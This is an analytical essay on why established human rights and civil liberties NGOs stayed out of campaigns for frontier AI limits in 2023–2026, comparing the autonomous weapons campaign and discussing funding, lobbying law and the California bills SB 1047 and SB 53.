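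At a staff-led organization such as Human Rights Watch, an employee who wanted it to call for the licensing of frontier models would take a memo to the head of her division. In the year to June 2024 the organization also had a programs director, a legal and policy director and a chief advocacy officer, any of whom might object. The senior staff would also have to decide who should handle the subject. Autonomous weapons fell naturally to the arms division, but frontier AI could go there or to the staff who work on business and human rights, and each group could reasonably leave it to the other. If the senior staff agreed, work could begin without a vote by supporters, but it might still start slowly. The October 2011 memo on autonomous weapons circulated for about a year.

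In a member-governed body such as Amnesty, a member might put a motion to her national section. If it passed, delegates from other countries would have to accept it, and the professional staff would have to find researchers. Delegates meet once a year, so a motion on the March 2023 letter could easily have reached them after the six-month pause it called for would have ended.

Each added approval stage lowers a proposal's chance of adoption as well as delaying it. A proposal that needs two approvals, each 50 percent likely, has a 25 percent chance, while one that needs five approvals, each 75 percent likely, has about a 24 percent chance. An organization with many stages therefore needs its decision-makers to be far more sympathetic to reach the same result. But members who have voted for a cause are more likely to work for it, and in practice a head office may draft much of what they vote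 on. Many respected NGOs have no mechanism for internal democracy, according to World Politics Review, so they don't hold such votes.

Wong's argument is about influence and applies only partly to the choice of issues. A strong center can help a coalition whose members want different things. According to openDemocracy's *Time for change*, the effort to win an arms trade treaty lacked a coherent agenda for years until the Control Arms coalition gave it common goals and tactics. But a few people at the center can reject an issue as quickly as they can adopt it. Human Rights Watch was staff-led both when it dismissed autonomous weapons in 2009 and when it called for a ban in 2012, so its structure cannot explain the change.

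### Keeping the respect of several audiences

Prominent groups have another reason for caution. In *The Authority Trap* (2017), Stroup and Wong argue that very few international NGOs enjoy the deference of several audiences at once. These audiences include governments, companies, the public and other NGOs, according to Political Science Now's announcement of a panel on the book. The more of them a group tries to keep, the fewer demands it can make that all of them will accept, so it ends up with what Stroup and Wong call "vanilla victories". Lesser-known groups are free to make radical demands, but their audiences generally ignore them.

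Suppose AI companies will tolerate mandatory testing, officials will also consider licensing, and a trade union wants a moratorium. A large advocacy group that needs to stay on good terms with all three will ask for testing, while a small group that needs only the union's respect can demand the moratorium.

Human Rights Watch's early caution over cluster munitions and arms transfers fits this theory, but its demand for a complete ban on killer robots fits less well. The theory can partly account for that demand, because a ban in 2012 would not have made any government give up a weapon it relied on and would have offended few audiences. The theory predicts that leading groups would be more cautious about limits on frontier AI, because these would affect products that companies were already selling.

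### Money that donors have already assigned

Many donors restrict their gifts to a particular purpose or period. Fund for Global Human Rights (2026) reported that such restrictions applied to $18.3 million of its $18.5 million in grant income for the year to June 2025. That share is unusually high because the fund passes money on to other groups, but campaigning organizations also depend on restricted gifts. In June 2019, $199 million of Human Rights Watch's $218.9 million in net assets was restricted, and the remaining $19.9 million would have covered less than three months of its spending.

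These figures somewhat overstate donors' control over the subjects a group works on. When a donor promises general support in yearly installments, accountants list the later ones as restricted until they come due. George Soros's $100 million gift to Human Rights Watch in 2010 was for international expansion over ten years, according to *Human Rights Watch*, a profile on the conservative watchdog site InfluenceWatch. This broad purpose left the group's staff considerable freedom.

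Some donors restrict the subjects their money can support. Human Rights Watch's *Policies and Guidelines on Donations* (2012) allowed it to refuse gifts that might harm its credibility or independence. That year it accepted $470,000 from a Saudi real estate magnate on the condition that the money not support LGBT advocacy in the Middle East and North Africa, according to NGO Monitor's *Human Rights Watch (HRW)*. NGO Monitor is a persistent critic of Human Rights Watch, but it also reports that the organization returned the money, ordered an investigation and in December 2020 published a policy against gifts that exclude social groups or fundamental rights issues. Explicit conditions like this are probably less common than staff guessing what a donor would dislike, which leaves no record.

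Donors can also stop giving. The MacArthur Foundation had given Human Rights Watch more than $32 million by its last donation in 2015, Bayrak reported in *As Atrocities Unfold, Those Documenting Rights Violations Are Getting Laid Off* (2024).

Public debate about frontier AI therefore came at a bad time for human rights groups. Human Rights Watch spent $107.8 million in the year to June 2024 and took in $77.7 million. Accounting may explain part of the gap, because a charity can record a large pledge in one year and spend it over several. But by April 2024 the organization was also cutting 39 jobs, almost 7 percent of its staff, including posts in research on women's rights and the US-Mexico border.

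In 2025 the US government made abrupt cuts to nearly all its foreign aid. Groups had to halt investigations and stop supporting victims, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Foreign Aid Cuts Harm Human Rights Globally* (2026). Human Rights Watch accepts no government money, directly or indirectly (*Financials*), so the cuts affected it mainly through its partners and through competition for private gifts. Many private foundations were also cutting back, according to *U.S. Government Slashes Human Rights Funding and Support*, by the Jewish aid organization AJWS. One in five of the groups AJWS works with lost at least 30 percent of their funding that year.

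Smaller American organizations had little left to spend on new issues. Physicians for Human Rights (2026) reported that its net assets fell from $4.7 million to $1.75 million in the year to June 2025. Its unrestricted net assets, which could have paid for work on a new issue, fell by 81 percent to about $600,000. WITNESS (2025), which helps people document abuses on video, reported that its net assets fell from $14.5 million to $11.5 million over the same period. Donors who fund AI safety could in principle have paid for work on frontier AI, but many advocates distrusted them.

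### The cap on lobbying

American tax law limits how much charities may spend on lobbying, meaning attempts to influence particular legislation. A charity can choose to be judged by a formula in section 4911 of the Internal Revenue Code, which sets the limit as a percentage of its spending. The percentage falls as spending rises. The table applies the formula to Human Rights Watch's expenses for the year to June 2024. The law excludes some fundraising costs from the spending it counts, but this does not change the result.

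| Part of the budget | Rate | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $106.3 million | 5% | $5.31 million |
| Sum | | $5.54 million |
| Most the law allows | | $1 million |

Under this formula, Human Rights Watch could spend less than 1 percent of its budget on lobbying. Every charity with qualifying expenses above $17 million has the same dollar ceiling, while one with $2 million in expenses may spend $250,000 on lobbying, or 12.5 percent. A charity may use no more than a quarter of its allowance to urge the public to contact legislators. One that exceeds its limits owes a 25 percent tax on the excess and can lose its tax exemption if it far exceeds them over several years.

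The lobbying cap affects the later stages of a campaign more than the decision to start one. Research and lawsuits normally fall outside it, so a charity could publish a long report on frontier models without using any of its allowance. A drive to pass a licensing bill would count toward the cap. A group that expects a long fight in Congress can set up a sister organization with much more freedom to lobby, but gifts to it are not tax-deductible.

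### Crowded fields

Bush and Hadden argue that competition makes new groups choose narrower missions. Founders can define their work broadly when a field has few organizations, but as it fills up they look for something nobody else is doing. The largest groups compete for the best-known countries and causes, which leaves the less popular ones to small specialists.

In 2005, Rob Mather, who founded the Against Malaria Foundation, considered a list of problems before choosing bed nets. He ruled out HIV because it already attracted more money and landmines because they were "political". The niche he chose was well funded, but many are not. WWF's American branch raised $433 million in 2022, while Pandas International raised about $330,000 in 2021.

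The research is more relevant to founders than to directors of existing groups, because so few missions change after the first year. In frontier AI, it best explains why people who cared about the subject started organizations devoted to it. Those organizations may also have given older groups an excuse to stay out. Many practitioners told Bush and Hadden that newcomers should avoid duplicating work, and a human rights director could say the same about a subject that several dedicated organizations already covered.

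The dedicated organizations would still have reason to want her help. Generalist groups were more than four times as likely as specialists to get attention in the media and policy debates, but they also tend to be larger and older, so their breadth may not be the cause.

### Large groups that did expand

Prominent organizations may find it easier to broaden their work because they can survive a mistake. Bush and Hadden cite the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that presented itself as part of a wider movement for social justice after the George Floyd protests of 2020. This attracted some new supporters and alienated others.

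Human Rights Watch added about 120 staff after the Soros gift. Its memo on killer robots came about a year later, but no source connects the two, and the organization needed less new money for that subject than for most. It already had an arms division with experience of two ban campaigns, and Harvard's law clinic shared the work on the first report. An organization can find it harder to drop a subject that has staff and partners than to refuse it at the start, and Human Rights Watch kept the campaign going through three years of deficits, from mid-2014 to mid-2017.

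Human Rights Watch grew from about 550 staff in 2020 to more than 600 a few years later, as it responded to crises in Ukraine, Sudan and elsewhere, but it had no lasting funds to support the larger staff. A spokesperson told Bayrak that the growth "was not sustainable", and layoffs followed in 2024. Managers who had just cut researchers on abortion rights and the border would have struggled to justify new posts on frontier AI.

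## The first demands for frontier AI limits, 2023

Human Rights Watch was already spending more than it took in when people began to demand limits on frontier AI in the spring of 2023. Over the next six months, researchers, doctors, company executives and two American senators proposed a pause on training, a halt to new releases and a system of licenses. They got attention much faster than the academics who warned about killer robots in 2007. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing within two months of the first open letter. But hardly any of the demands came from an established NGO, and the two organizations that came closest are both doubtful cases.

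### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts should write common safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

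A prosecutor has to meet that standard to prove that something has already happened, but a developer would have had to meet it to prove that nothing would go badly wrong. In a footnote, the signatories cited as precedent a principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". This rule is much weaker because it allows reasonable risks. A company trying to comply could not have known which of the two it had to meet.

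The limit at GPT-4 was also hard to apply, because the signatories gave no measure of a model's power and developers cannot be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it. The pause would also have restricted OpenAI the most, because a competitor with a weaker model could have kept training until it caught up. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July.

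The signatories gave four examples of technologies that society had held back: human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make microbes more dangerous to study them. Campaigners against killer robots had pointed to the treaty on blinding lasers. Companies were not selling any of the signatories' four examples to the public, whereas OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4.

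Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI for many years, argued in TIME on 29 March that six months was far too short for humanity to close the gap in its preparations. The institute also asked for more conventional regulation. It published policy recommendations on 12 April, and in October it joined Encode Justice, a youth organization, in a letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*.

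The institute had also published an open letter in 2015. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* describes that letter, in which Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak and about 1,000 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By then the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was two years old and diplomats were discussing the subject in Geneva, so the signatories were supporting an effort that others were running. The people who signed the pause letter in 2023 had no such campaign to join. By August 2026 it had 31,810 signatures, but individuals can sign without committing their employers to anything.

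### A complaint about a product

Marc Rotenberg, the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit research group in Washington, had signed the pause letter, according to NBC Boston's *OpenAI Faces Complaint to FTC*. On 30 March, CAIDP filed a complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. CAIDP asked the FTC to "halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI" and to require an independent assessment before any future release. OpenAI could have kept training new models in the meantime.

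The center probably asked for less than the letter's signatories because of the law it was using. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes, or "is likely to cause", substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. A complainant therefore doesn't need to show that anyone has already been harmed. But a model still in training has no customers, so a law about dealings with consumers is hard to apply to it.

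Much of the center's evidence came from OpenAI. The company had acknowledged that GPT-4 carried risks of bias, disinformation, weapons proliferation and cyberattacks, and the center argued that no other industry could sell a product with so many known risks and then disclaim responsibility. The center also cited a senator's account of a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl and a chatbot called My AI advised them on how to lie to the girl's parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Because it was a test, the example did not involve harm to a real child.

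The complaint also drew on the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 statement endorsed by more than 300 experts and 70 organizations. Under the guidelines, an institution should deploy an AI system only after adequate evaluation, and must shut it down if people can no longer control it. Dozens of organizations had thus accepted the principle behind many of the 2023 demands years before anyone asked them to campaign on it.

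In July the center complained that the FTC had never acknowledged its filing, although the agency had confirmed receipt to CIO Dive in March. A few days later, news broke that the FTC was investigating OpenAI over privacy, data security and harm to consumers, including reputational harm. The agency also asked how the company developed and trained its models, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). Rotenberg welcomed the investigation, but it is unclear whether his complaint prompted it. The FTC did not stop OpenAI from releasing models.

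The center was at step 3 on the scale of adoption, with its own demand and staff working on it. But because it worked only on AI, it did not have to decide whether to take staff off another subject, as an older group would have. It is also not a typical dedicated AI organization, because its earlier work had mainly concerned democratic values and national AI policies.

Older groups asked for less than a halt. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*, described a coordinated effort by civil society groups on both sides of the Atlantic to urge regulators to act quickly. One of them was BEUC, an established NGO and federation of European consumer organizations.

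### Doctors and self-improving AI

On 9 May five health specialists published *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* in the journal BMJ Global Health (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). The article supported calls for a moratorium on self-improving general AI, meaning a system that could in theory learn the full range of human tasks and make itself more capable. The press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, presents the article as a broader call to stop AI research until governments regulate the technology. Few medical organizations could have supported that, since AI research also produces tools for diagnosis and treatment, and the article itself acknowledges AI's promise in healthcare.

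Two of the five held senior posts in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), Ruth Mitchell as board chair and Carlos Umaña as co-president. IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 and proposed the campaign against nuclear weapons in 2006. If IPPNW had adopted the demand, an established NGO with experience of a successful treaty campaign would have been calling for a limit on frontier AI seven weeks after the date on the pause letter.

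IPPNW seems not to have adopted the demand for a halt to general AI. The AI demands on its website concern nuclear weapons and nuclear power. It wants the nine nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of the command and control of their weapons, and it denies that nuclear power can solve AI's energy needs. Both demands are close to its existing work, whereas a halt to general AI would not have been. It set up its working group on AI only in October 2025, at a congress in Nagasaki.

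The doctors nevertheless saw a connection between the two subjects. Their article lists three threats from the misuse of AI: surveillance and manipulation, killer robots, and the loss of jobs. Established NGOs were already campaigning on the weapons, so Mitchell and Umaña could have presented general AI to them as a related problem.

### Warnings and license proposals from the industry

A week after the doctors' article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared before a Senate subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. He preferred this kind of threshold to one based on computing power, but The Washington Times (2023) reported that when Senator Jon Ossoff asked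 which capabilities worried him, he was reluctant to explain. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines, and an agency that could recall products.

Altman and Marcus also supported an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked organization that inspects nuclear sites. According to the law firm Pillsbury, OpenAI proposed an authority on 22 May that could inspect and restrict the deployment of the most capable systems, and require audits of them. Governments would have had to create such a body before anyone could campaign for stricter rules within it.

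On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a dedicated AI organization, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Altman signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the field. The statement contains no pause, license or ban, so executives could sign it without committing to any limit on training larger models.

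Journalists at the Los Angeles Times (2023) suggested the warning might be a marketing ploy. The Elders, a group of former political leaders that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, took it seriously, but it did not make them trust the companies more. The group was alarmed that chief executives admitted to building systems nobody fully understood, and concluded that the industry could not regulate itself. It asked governments to cooperate on AI but did not ask for a halt.

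In September the two senior members of the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a plan for a law. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists licensing by an independent body as the first of the plan's five parts. The licenses would cover general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models for risky uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023). Civil liberties groups already worked on facial recognition, so the plan gave them a reason to support a law that would also restrict frontier models, though licensing itself soon became disputed. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, Inside Privacy (2023) reported. A September 2024 copy in the policy database AGORA still lists the plan as a proposal.

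American voters seemed open to limits on AI. Common Dreams reported that in a May 2023 Data for Progress survey, 52 percent of Democrats, 57 percent of independents and 58 percent of Republicans thought the United States should slow down AI progress, and 62 percent of voters supported a federal agency for AI. Voters may not have cared much about the issue, but an advocacy group that had backed a pause would not have been going against public opinion.

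### Nine traits compared

Political scientists expect causes with certain traits to attract campaigns more easily. The table compares autonomous weapons in 2012, when Human Rights Watch took them up, with frontier AI in 2023.

| Trait | Autonomous weapons, 2012 | Frontier AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | None | None from the catastrophes critics feared; some from older AI systems |
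| Chain of blame | Unclear: commander, programmer or manufacturer | Developers easy to name, but other people's choices would often come between a model and the harm |
| Clear object to ban | Weapons that attack without a human choosing the target | Models "more powerful than GPT-4", with no agreed measure |
| Law to build on | The laws of war and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers | Consumer protection law and voluntary principles |
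| Forum | The CCW, which had already banned a weapon | None for a worldwide limit |
| Coalition with free staff | Veterans of two successful ban campaigns, though some were busy | A few dedicated organizations; many older groups short of money |
| Friendly states | None had offered to sponsor a ban | None had offered to sponsor a pause |
| Agreement among experts | Divided | Divided |
| Messengers | Academics, a Nobel laureate and Human Rights Watch itself | A technology nonprofit, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies |

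Frontier AI was at a disadvantage to killer robots on the object, the law, the forum, the coalition and the messengers. The two were roughly level on victims, blame, friendly states and expert agreement.

### The missing victims

Autonomous weapons and blinding lasers attracted campaigns when they had no victims, so a lack of victims cannot be enough to keep a campaign from forming. Frontier AI's lack of victims therefore cannot by itself explain why the older groups were absent in 2023, although Keck and Sikkink's theory would support that explanation.

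The absence of victims may still have made a campaign for frontier AI limits less likely, since Richard Moyes gave explosive weapons, which were already killing people, priority over autonomous ones. A group may be willing to act without victims when it has a suitable law and experienced partners, but not when it lacks those too, and two cases are too few to rule this out.

AI in general already had victims in 2023, and established groups were defending them. A group that worked on AI therefore had to choose between helping these people, whom a pause would not have helped, and protecting the possible victims of future systems. Human Rights Watch's arms division faced an easier version of this choice, because it used the same lawyers, treaties and diplomatic contacts to help victims of other weapons and to campaign against robots.

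### Which differences remain

The leading groups dismissed autonomous weapons in 2009. Comparing that year with 2012 is more informative than comparing the weapons with frontier AI, because most of the weapons' traits stayed the same. In both years the weapons had no victims and no sponsoring government, experts were divided, and campaigners could use the same laws of war and the same UN treaty. The coalition changed most, because the treaty on cluster munitions had come into force by 2012 and its campaigners could take on new work.

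Some rows in the table also describe results of the decision to campaign. Human Rights Watch, for example, was a powerful messenger against killer robots in 2012 because it had decided to campaign against them. What the ban would cover was also less clear than its slogan. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* counts Britain, Israel and Norway as already deploying autonomous weapons, while Human Rights Watch told diplomats that fully autonomous ones did not yet exist. Campaigners settled on a simple demand and put off the definition, and a coalition on frontier AI could have done the same.

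The executives' support for regulation may have put some advocates off, but an independent spokesperson would probably not have been enough to win them over. The academics who warned about killer robots had no products to sell, and disarmament groups still turned them down for years. Mitchell and Umaña were respected doctors who led an organization with a Nobel Peace Prize, and even they do not seem to have persuaded it to join them.

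The law, the forum and the coalition remain, and none of them depended on Human Rights Watch's decision. In 2012 its staff could name the rules a killer robot would break, the UN meeting that could ban it and the former colleagues to call. An employee who proposed a pause in 2023 could not have named their equivalents as easily. The FTC complaint is a partial exception because it relied on a law and went to an agency, but both were limited to commerce in one country.

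The two cases cannot show which of the three factors mattered most, because the factors occurred together. The disarmament coalition existed largely because its members had spent twenty years working on the laws of war in forums like the CCW. Frontier AI had no equivalent history, so a group that wanted to act would have had to build the partnerships and the legal argument at the same time.

### Explaining a refusal afterwards

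A skeptic can object that it is always possible to find some trait that explains why a group stayed out. If a coin toss decided whether each of the nine traits was favorable, separately for each cause, any two causes would differ on 4.5 traits on average, and the chance that they differed on none would be 1 in 512. The table shows five differences, about what one might expect if the traits had nothing to do with the outcome.

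The choice of rows in the table is also partly a matter of judgment. Experts disagreed about both killer robots and frontier AI, but over different questions. The roboticists Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey disagreed about whether robots could obey the laws of war, though neither doubted that armies were interested in them. On frontier AI, experts disagreed about whether there was a serious danger at all. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House science official, called the fear "very unfounded" and a distraction from current concerns, according to Fortune (2023). Counting this as a difference would give six rows to choose from instead of five.

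The objection is a good one against the table alone. It is weaker against the comparison between 2009 and 2012, because most of the traits stayed the same and so could not have caused the change. That comparison suggests the change came from having experienced staff available, but it covers only one subject, and the ICRC president's speech and Article 36's call for a ban also came between the two dates.

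A fairer test would be to predict who will act. If a usable law and forum matter most, consumer groups should demand limits on frontier AI before human rights groups do, because they can use courts and agencies that already hear complaints about products. If victims matter most, demands should follow the first well-documented injuries, whichever groups are best placed to sue. Public Citizen's lawsuit under California's law on unfair business practices would lend some support to the first prediction if it had been made in 2023, but it is too late to make that prediction now.

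The contrast between the two cases may also be smaller than it looks. Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons five years after Sharkey's first appeal in 2007, while the first major public demands on frontier AI came only in 2023. It is therefore fairer to compare 2023 with 2007, when no established NGO campaigned against killer robots either. Unlike the obscure academics of 2007, though, the signatories of the 2023 demand for a pause were well known, so established groups could hardly have missed it.

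## Civil liberties groups and the licensing of frontier models, 2023–2026

In 2024, while Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's plan to license AI models was still a proposal, California legislators debated a bill that came close to requiring a license. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, would not support the bill unless legislators changed it. Most of the EFF's reasons would apply to any law that let officials decide who may build or release a model.

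### What the groups work on

EFF is mainly concerned with what governments and large companies do with AI. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, EFF first discussed software that helps officials decide who keeps a government job or who may take refuge in the United States. It objected to experimental tools in policing and immigration enforcement, and wanted agencies to invite public comment before they adopted automated systems for such decisions. It asked that rules on generative AI be narrow and address actual harms. EFF also favors open-source AI and antitrust enforcement, because many AI systems need so much computing power that a few corporations could end up in control.

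The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, have also pressed for protection against discrimination and invasions of privacy. Since 2025 both have opposed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws.

In 2021, the international digital rights group Access Now, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch helped draft an open letter that called for a ban on facial recognition and similar technology where it enables mass surveillance. Amnesty has investigated a Dutch tax authority algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. Human Rights Watch has studied an algorithm that ranked poor families in Jordan for cash aid. Researchers could interview people whom these algorithms had harmed, and neither algorithm resembled a frontier model.

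### How a license would work

A licensing law needs a threshold, usually an amount of computation, so that it does not cover every small program. Under a training license, a developer planning a run above the threshold would describe the model, its security and the planned tests to an agency, which could refuse permission or attach conditions. Under a release license, the developer would apply after training and submit test results. The agency could then judge an actual model, but by then thieves might have copied it or the company's staff might already be using it.

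Either kind of license requires the agency to know who is training large models, decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough, and be able to stop a developer. Civil liberties groups distrust all three powers. They also use "license" in another sense. The "AI licensing schemes" that EFF attacked in its 2025 comments are payments to copyright owners for training data, not government permits.

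The California bill was SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. Its June 2024 version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power to train. It required developers to write a safety plan before training and to assess the model's risks before release. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

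The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) denied that this was a licensing regime. But its amendments required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before each release, so in practice the certificate would have worked much like a license issued by a private firm. The table compares the bill with three later ones.

| Bill | Main duties of the developer | Who would check | Largest penalty |
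|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, June 2024 version | Safety plan before training; risk assessment and, from 2028, an auditor's certificate before release | Private auditors with state accreditation | 10% of the model's development cost without labor; 30% for later violations |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents | Nobody outside the company before release | $1 million per violation |
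| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | State officials, after an incident or violation | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Disclosure and incident reports; audits | Private auditors with federal licenses | $1 million per violation |

### Cost and open models

EFF's first worry was that only the richest companies could comply. In March 2024, it argued to the state senate that the definitions were so unclear that few people would understand their duties, which would favor the corporations with the most money (EFF, 2024). If an audit and its paperwork cost $5 million, they would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but 50 percent to the cost of a $10 million one.

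Wiener's supporters could answer that the $100 million threshold exempted the second company. The Chamber of Progress and TechNet, both technology trade associations, also opposed the bill, which would be odd if large companies expected to gain from it. But OpenAI's chief executive had suggested licensing in 2023, and Anthropic later backed the milder SB 53.

A high threshold can miss capable models. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halved, a developer could use twice as many operations before the bill applied. A limit based on a company's size can miss them too. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations later objected that SB 53 exempted developers with smaller revenues from its main duties, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build powerful models. But lowering either limit to catch such firms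 also puts more of them at the disadvantage that EFF described. The argument about incumbents therefore applies to some licenses much more than others, and a narrow license avoids it only by leaving out some capable models.

Open models are harder to accommodate because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can download, run and alter it. No agency can recall those copies. In August 2024 Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that build or distribute open software, told Wiener they supported the responsible development of AI but wanted changes to protect the open-source community. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a civil liberties group in Washington, had already told the federal government that open models brought many benefits and that it wanted more research into their marginal risks, the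 dangers they add beyond those of existing tools like the internet.

The Assembly committee had tried to address this concern in June. Its amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, and anyone who spent at least 3 × 10^25 operations modifying a covered model would count as a developer too. But a company still could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a modified copy would cause critical harm. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but one that publishes weights has to predict what strangers will do with them, so the rule was much harder for it to satisfy. Someone who thinks a dangerous model should not be downloadable will see that difficulty as the purpose of the rule, so the dispute is about how dangerous the models are.

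### Permission to publish

EFF has fought government licensing of software before. In the 1990s it supported Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who sued the US government over rules that required a license to export encryption code, which included publishing it online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

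A license to release a model resembles those rules, and CDT warned that the government might have to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. Industry has made the argument more bluntly. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* called the bill "questionably constitutional". *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, from the trade group NetChoice, made the related objection that New York's bill would compel companies to speak by making them describe their safety plans.

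Defenders of licensing can reply that Bernstein wanted to publish code that other mathematicians would read, whereas nobody reads a model's billions of weights to learn what its developer thinks. A company that sells access to a model provides a service, and governments license many services. The prior restraint objection is also stronger against a license to publish weights than against a license to train, because a company that trains a model has not yet published anything. A disclosure law avoids prior restraint and faces only the complaint that it compels speech, and governments already make companies publish facts about many other products.

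### Customer records and official discretion

An agency cannot license training runs that it does not know about. SB 1047 therefore covered anyone who operated a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, a speed at which 10^26 operations take about 11.6 days. Operators had to record the identity, payment details, business purpose and internet addresses of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and give them to state officials on request.

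EFF called this a privacy problem. It also objected to requiring that operators be able to shut a model down, arguing that vague rules about when officials could demand a shutdown could allow government control of models with lawful uses.

The bill's defenders could reply that hardly any private individual rents a cluster for days at a time, and that cloud companies already measure use for billing. This is a good answer to concerns about how many people the bill affects, but a weaker one to concerns about officials' access to the records. Under the bill as the committee describes it, officials can get the records "upon request", with no mention of a judge. Requiring a court order would have met much of the objection without hiding large training runs from the state.

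EFF was at least as worried about the discretion in the March bill, which covered listed harms and other threats "of comparable severity". It asked who would decide what was comparable, by what measure and with whose advice. EFF also doubted that anyone could certify a model as safe. Its letter used an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who pointed out that a phishing email looks like any other email. The harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

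The example works well for phishing but less well for the harms in SB 1047. Detailed instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous whoever asks for them, and the bill also covered models acting on their own, with no user to blame, in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did the same. An agency could license models on those grounds without judging every ordinary use.

By June legislators had addressed some of EFF's other complaints. An earlier amendment had dropped the undefined phrase "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" from the definition of a safety incident. The committee then removed a provision that let developers certify their own models as harmless before training them, and put the new agency under a five-member board with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community. But the clause on harms of comparable severity and the requirement to keep customer records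 stayed, and EFF kept its position of "support if amended".

In August 2024, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* objected that the bill's board could oversee the computing thresholds but had no duty to update them as AI proved safe. Under the later SB 53, a state department can only recommend new thresholds, and the legislature has to adopt them. This keeps officials from widening the law on their own, but the definitions will probably lag behind the technology.

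### From SB 1047 to SB 53

None of the 39 organizations that registered full support for SB 1047 with the committee in June 2024 was a privacy or civil liberties group. EFF and Oakland Privacy, a local group, were the only two listed as "support if amended", and the opponents were business associations. The ACLU, EPIC, Access Now, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty were not on the list. Their absence is weak evidence of their views, because registering is voluntary and most of them were unlikely to register with a California committee.

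Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His message partly resembled EFF's case, since he objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. But he also thought the bill might miss small, specialized models that were just as dangerous, and he said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. EFF wanted the bill to focus on CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would let researchers and small companies compete, and had not asked for a wider law.

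SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, kept CalCompute and dropped the customer records, the shutdown duty and the board. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must explain how they manage catastrophic risk but do not have to meet any particular standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it a "very light-touch approach". Late amendments had removed independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold.

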